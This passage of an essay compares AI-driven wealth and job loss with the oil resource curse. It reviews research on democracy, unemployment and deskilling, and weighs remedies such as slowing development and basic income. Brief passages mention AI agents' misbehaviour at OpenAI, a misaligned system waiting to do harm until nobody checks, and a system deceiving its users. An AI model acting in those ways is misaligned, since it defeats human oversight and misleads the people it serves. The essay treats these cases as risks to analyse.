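Oil money lets a ruler neglect his people but doesn't force him to. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had the same autocrat for decades. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison Drago and Laine cite, think rulers build welfare states when they fear a revolt, as Oman's did.

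Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 to find out whether oil generally keeps dictators in power. He tested three explanations for why it might. A government with oil can keep taxes low and hand out favours, so fewer people demand a say in how it spends money. It can also pay for more police. And oil sales can grow the economy without the social changes, such as better education, that tend to make people demand democracy. Ross found at least limited support for all three explanations, and all three could apply to a government living on AI profits.

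Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) challenged this research with data going back to 1800. A country may have been undemocratic long before anyone found oil there, so they checked whether each country changed as its resource income rose. They found no sign of a curse, and most of the 53 resource-reliant countries they examined had become more democratic.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. Countries without oil had also become more democratic, and by a much larger amount. From 1940 to 1980, significant oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost the same rate, but after 1980 the other countries did so more than twice as often. For countries with at least $500 of oil per person, the gap was fivefold. Andersen and Ross think a wave of nationalisations in the 1970s caused the change.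 Before then, a few foreign companies had kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries, and afterwards governments kept it.

This explanation complicates the comparison with AI, whose profits go to private companies. A government that has to tax a few AI companies is in a weaker position than a ruler who owns the oil wells, because the companies can threaten to move. Citizens might then lose power to the companies' owners while elections continued as before. The oil statistics would not show this loss, because they measure only how democratic governments are.

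*The Political Resource Curse*, by Wiens, Poast and Clark, offers some comfort to people in rich democracies. It covers 166 countries from 1816 to 2006 and finds that an autocracy is less likely to become a democracy if it depends more on natural resources, but that dependence has no appreciable effect on whether an existing democracy survives. Norway had an honest bureaucracy, working courts and a critical press before it found oil, and it put the oil money into a public fund now worth over $300,000 per citizen.

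On this evidence, AI profits would help dictators stay in power but would not affect established democracies. But Norway gets only about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil, and Norwegians still staff its army, courts and tax offices. No country has ever run without its people's work, so Wiens and colleagues could not test what would happen to a democracy that did.

The effect of oil on democracy also varies a great deal. *Oil discoveries and democracy* estimates that, after a peak in discoveries, the level of democracy is on average 8 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll found that a huge discovery in Guyana had not transformed the country's politics as the theory predicts. In *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, Schmoll and Swenson conclude that researchers still don't agree whether the curse exists,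 but they see substantial evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments survive.

If rulers listen to people whose taxes they need, citizens should gain power when oil production falls. Andersen, Hamang and Ross tested this in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (2022), using 36 countries whose production had fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after peak production, 33 of them were more democratic. Other countries were changing too, but after 15 years the oil producers had gained about 9 points more than the general trend on a 100-point democracy scale. Government revenue fell, pro-democracy protests became more common and elections became more competitive.

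This is good evidence for the mechanism, although something else might have happened in those countries at about the same time. It gives less reason to hope that a country could recover from the intelligence curse. When the oil ran down, governments could turn to their people for taxes again, but people who had lost their jobs to machines would have no wages to tax.

### How workers got the vote

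In the early nineteenth century, European landowners and manufacturers needed millions of workers, but most of those workers couldn't vote, so being needed was not enough to give people political power. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that elites extended the vote because they feared a revolution. Elites could have handed out bread instead, but once the crowds had gone home, people would have had no guarantee of getting bread again the next year. The vote was a more credible promise because it let poorer people demand a share every year.

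Fear of revolution is hard to measure. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) relies on revolutions in neighbouring countries, which frighten rulers whatever conditions are like at home. Its evidence from Europe between 1820 and 1938 fits the theory, with some signs that wars also led governments to extend the vote. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* cites 1848, when revolutions in France and parts of Germany preceded democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands.

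Peaceful protest also mattered. In a study of Britain's Reform Act of 1832, Aidt and Franck found that unrest affected the general election of 1831, but that members of parliament voting on the bill responded to meetings, demonstrations and petitions.

Unemployed people can riot, march and sign petitions, so job loss alone would not take away the power that won the vote, but machines that guard rulers might. Drago and Laine cite a study of how weapons affected power in the ancient world. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers had bronze weapons, and they dominated everyone else. When smiths learned to work iron, which was far more common, rulers could arm large parts of the population, and power spread more widely. Armed drones that need few soldiers could concentrate power again.

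Job loss seems to weaken people politically, but the replacement of soldiers and police may weaken them more. If a law kept everyone in work while drones replaced the army, workers could still strike, but a ruler with enough machines could wait until they gave up. If machines instead took every civilian job but the army still consisted of conscripts, whose parents were among the unemployed, the ruler would have a strong reason to keep those parents fed.

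In both cases the machines obey the ruler, so this link is a way that job loss could lead to concentrated power. It is not a reason to think that job loss would make an AI system disobey.

### What the unemployed of Marienthal lost

In 1929 and 1930 a textile factory closed in Marienthal, an Austrian village that depended on it. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel described the result in *Marienthal* (1933), one of the first close studies of an unemployed community. About three-quarters of the 478 families were living on unemployment relief. People had more free time, but within two years they were borrowing about half as many books from the workers' library, even though it had stopped charging for loans. Men walked slowly, stopped often in the street and could hardly say how they had spent the day. Women, who still had to cook, clean and look after children, kept more of their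 routine.

The Marienthal families had lost money as well as work, and their mood varied with how much money they had left. Jahoda and her colleagues classed each family's attitude as unbroken, resigned, despairing or apathetic. Unbroken families had an average of 34 schillings a month for each adult or the equivalent in children, resigned ones 30, despairing ones 25 and apathetic ones 19. So although Marienthal looks like strong evidence that people need work as well as money, it can't show on its own what would have happened if relief had replaced all the lost wages.

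An experiment in Bangladesh separated the effect of having a job from the effect of having an income. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Reshmaan Hussam, Erin Kelley and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees, living in camps with very little paid work, to receive a weekly payment, a simple job with the same weekly pay, or neither. The job improved psychological wellbeing substantially more than the cash did, and 66 per cent of those who had the job were willing to continue for a while without pay.

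The refugees were poor and idle, so the result may not apply to people with hobbies, savings and friends nearby. A trial in Austria provides evidence from a rich country. From 2020 the regional employment service offered a guaranteed job to everyone who had been unemployed for at least a year in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that now includes Marienthal. *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal* (Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner, 2023) compared people who started at once with similar people who had to wait a few months. Those with jobs had more money, more structure to their days, more social contact and a stronger sense of contributing to something. The comparison included only 62 people and can't separate the effects of the job from those of the extra income.

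Cash alone helps very poor people. Joel McGuire, Caspar Kaiser and Anders Bach-Mortensen (2022) combined 45 studies of cash payments in low- and middle-income countries and found a small improvement in wellbeing, about a tenth of a standard deviation. In an American trial, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They felt less stressed in the first year, but the improvement had faded by the second. They also worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than a comparison group that received $50 a month.

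None of these trials shows what cash does for people who have lost all prospect of work, since most of the American recipients could still find jobs. But together with the refugee experiment, they suggest that a basic income would prevent much, but not all, of the kind of misery seen in Marienthal.

### Activity, being needed and what the neighbours think

If work gives people something that money doesn't, it could be the activity itself, which a choir or a vegetable garden might replace. It could also be the knowledge that somebody needs the result, which is harder to replace when a machine can produce the same thing.

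A small experiment suggests that people want more from work than something to do. In *Man's Search for Meaning*, Dan Ariely, Emir Kamenica and Dražen Prelec (2008) paid students to assemble Lego figures, with slightly less pay for each new one. The experimenter put some students' finished figures aside, but took other students' figures apart in front of them and handed back the pieces to use again. The students whose figures were kept built 10.6 on average before stopping, compared with 7.2 for the rest, although both groups had the same pay scale. Nobody needed any of the figures, so even a weak sense that the result would last made a difference.

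The refugees' job also suggests that work doesn't have to be vital to give people a purpose. They collected simple data, and the job improved their lives even though no one in the camp would have gone hungry without it. But they may have believed that the researchers needed the data. A job that a machine could obviously do in a second might feel more like assembling Lego for someone to take apart.

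Being needed may also be more personal than economists assume. In the survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 81 per cent of American workers said paid work was extremely or very important to their role in their family, more than the 70 per cent who said the same about their sense of meaning and purpose. A father who pays the rent is needed by three or four particular people. If the state pays each of them an income directly, they will be just as well off, but they will no longer need him for the rent.

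Other people's expectations matter too. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014), in *Changing Identity*, followed Germans who were unemployed until they reached retirement. They became noticeably more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although their days changed little. A plausible explanation is that people no longer expected them to have a job.

This supports Bostrom's suggestion that unemployment would hurt less in a world where nobody worked, and Scripter's fear for the joiner who loses her trade while her neighbours keep theirs. Job loss can clearly lead to a loss of purpose today, and the experiments make this the best supported of the three links. But part of the harm comes from being unemployed among people with jobs, and that part may disappear once nearly everybody is out of work.

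### People who stop practising

In the earlier example, the port's managers lost control because nobody remembered how to run it by hand. Researchers have begun to find similar cases on a small scale.

Doctors at four Polish clinics began using AI to help them find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations the doctors did without AI, before and after the clinics introduced it. The share in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The doctors may have become less attentive because they were used to AI pointing out growths. But the researchers did not assign the AI at random, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the decline.

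Experiments on learners are more conclusive. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to use a software library that was new to them, and gave half of them an AI assistant. In a test afterwards, the programmers with AI scored 50 per cent on average and the others 67 per cent. The AI users did not finish the task significantly faster. Those who used the assistant mainly to explain ideas scored much higher on the test than those who let it write the code.

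In Turkey, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school students studying mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice sessions than students without one, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without help. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. People may therefore lose skills because of how they use AI, which they can change.

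The skill to check a machine's work only helps if people use that skill. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had received 20 hours of training in how to use AI, to diagnose medical cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers put serious errors into the advice on some cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the doctors who got correct advice. The doctors were free to ignore the advice, but many still accepted it.

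More reliable machines can make this worse. Suppose an AI system makes a mistake in one of every 100 prescriptions, and a careful pharmacist catches nine out of ten, so one prescription in 1,000 goes out wrong. A new version makes only one mistake in 500. The pharmacist finds so few that she stops looking closely and catches only one in ten. Now 1.8 prescriptions in 1,000 go out wrong, although the machine is five times as reliable. The danger is greater with a misaligned system, because it could wait to do harm until nobody was checking.

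Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing control. Most people can no longer extract a square root by hand, but they still control their calculators, which almost never get one wrong. A skill matters for control if people need it to notice faults or to carry on when the machine stops. In 2013, for example, the American aviation regulator urged airlines to give pilots more practice flying by hand, because it worried that pilots relied too much on automatic systems.

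Checking AI systems may be harder than flying a plane by hand, because there is so much to check. METR's investigators were skilled but still needed an AI model to get through the Hugging Face transcripts, and more practice would not have changed that.

Job loss can make the loss of skill worse. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to invest less in a skill as soon as they believe machines will take it over. A student who thinks AI will do all accounting by 2035 has little reason to study accounting in 2027, and a firm has little reason to train her. If the forecast is wrong, the country will be short of accountants, and even if it is right, the country may be short of people who can tell when the machines' accounts are false.

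The link from dependence to loss of control is therefore plausible, but there is evidence only for its first step. Researchers have shown that people learn less and check less when they rely on AI for weeks or months, though nobody has shown that a whole profession has lost the ability to supervise its machines. A profession that foresaw this loss could require its members to keep in practice.

### Slowing down

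Slowing the development of AI is the most obvious candidate for a single remedy. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between governments. An open letter by employees also argued for slowing down that year.

The speed of automation can matter as much for wages as how far it eventually goes. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages keep growing if automation is slow enough and some tasks always remain for people. If machines can eventually do every task, slower automation only delays the collapse in wages.

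Slowing down could reduce the risk of takeover more directly. OpenAI took weeks to connect the early signs of its agents' misbehaviour, and more time between generations of models would give developers a better chance to understand such signs. But if only the careful companies slow down, a careless one may catch up and release the first system that people can't control.

A slow transition could either help or harm people's sense of meaning. A musician of 55 might finish her career before machines took her audience, and her grandchildren might grow up knowing how to live without jobs. But the German pensioners were better off once nobody expected them to work, so much of the pain of joblessness may come from being out of work while others aren't. If so, a slow transition would spread that pain over more years and more people.

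Slower frontier development also leaves firms free to use the models they already have. Most companies use today's AI for only a small part of what it could do, so jobs could keep disappearing for years after research stopped. And slowing down passes the common-cause test almost as trivially as removing AI would. It gives people time, and the benefit depends on whether they use it to make AI systems safer and prepare for lower wages.

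### Sharing the money

A basic income would replace lost wages, but recipients would need a reason to expect the payments to continue. The crowd in Acemoglu and Robinson's example had the same problem, because it had no assurance that it would keep getting bread. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half to help with a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. Alaskans could vote him out, and he withdrew from the next election shortly before polling day. People who had no vote, or whose votes no longer mattered, would have had no way to respond to the cut.

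Drago and Laine also worry that most of the money would have to come from AI companies, and that a country that taxed them heavily might fall behind one that didn't. A payment would do little to preserve the influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose.

Shares in AI companies would protect people better than a monthly payment if the shares came with votes. A government can stop a payment more easily than it can take back property from millions of voters. But any such scheme depends heavily on having good institutions first, as the Norwegian example shows. Americans may be open to the idea, since 59 per cent of adults told the Imagining the Digital Future Center that the wealth from AI should be widely shared, but 60 per cent said workers must adapt instead of expecting outside help.

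Neither remedy would make an AI system less likely to be misaligned, and shared ownership could make a misaligned one harder to stop. Suppose every household in a country gets half its income from dividends on AI companies. The safety agency then finds that the most profitable system has been deceiving its users, and wants to shut it down for a year. Today the shareholders would object, but under shared ownership the whole electorate would lose money and have a reason to object. A basic income paid from a tax on AI profits would create the same conflict.

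### Protecting human work

Contracts like the one the American screenwriters won, and accurate labels on songs and books, address the loss of meaning better than money does, because they keep people making things for audiences who know that people made them. They also protect some incomes. The Austrian job guarantee suggests that government-arranged work can still give people structure and company, so protected jobs need not be pointless.

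But a contract covers only the people who already have the job. Studios that can't replace their writers can still hire fewer beginners, and in twenty years the protected writers will have retired. A label costs less, but it helps only people whose customers care who did the work, and few companies will pay extra for an invoice typed by a person.

Protecting jobs does almost nothing to prevent an AI takeover. It could even give the public false confidence that somebody was in control, if a law preserved a worker's job by requiring her to approve a machine's decisions but left her no time to check them. A useful law would give her that time, and would require her to practise and to be tested occasionally on whether she notices deliberate mistakes.

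| Remedy | Job loss | Loss of control | Loss of meaning | How it could make things worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower development | Gives investment and new jobs time to catch up | Gives developers time to find and correct faults | Gives people time to adapt | Prolongs the years when some people have jobs and others don't; careless developers may catch up |
| Basic income | Replaces wages | Doesn't make AI systems safer | Relieves poverty but doesn't make people feel needed | People depend on whoever pays it |
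| Shared ownership | Replaces wages with income that is harder to take away | Spreads power among people but doesn't make AI systems safer | Much the same as basic income | Voters lose money when someone shuts down a dangerous system |
| Contracts and labels | Protect some people who already have jobs | Have almost no effect | Keep some human work and its audience | Beginners may find it harder to get in; human approval can become a formality |

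Slower development is the only remedy that could lessen all three threats, and only if people use the extra time well. The other remedies can be combined, since a guaranteed job or an accurate label provides some of what an income does not. The conflict between dividends and safety depends partly on what pays for the dividends. If one AI system were shut down, a public fund with small stakes in every industry would lose less than a fund that owned only AI companies, unless the other industries could no longer run without that system.
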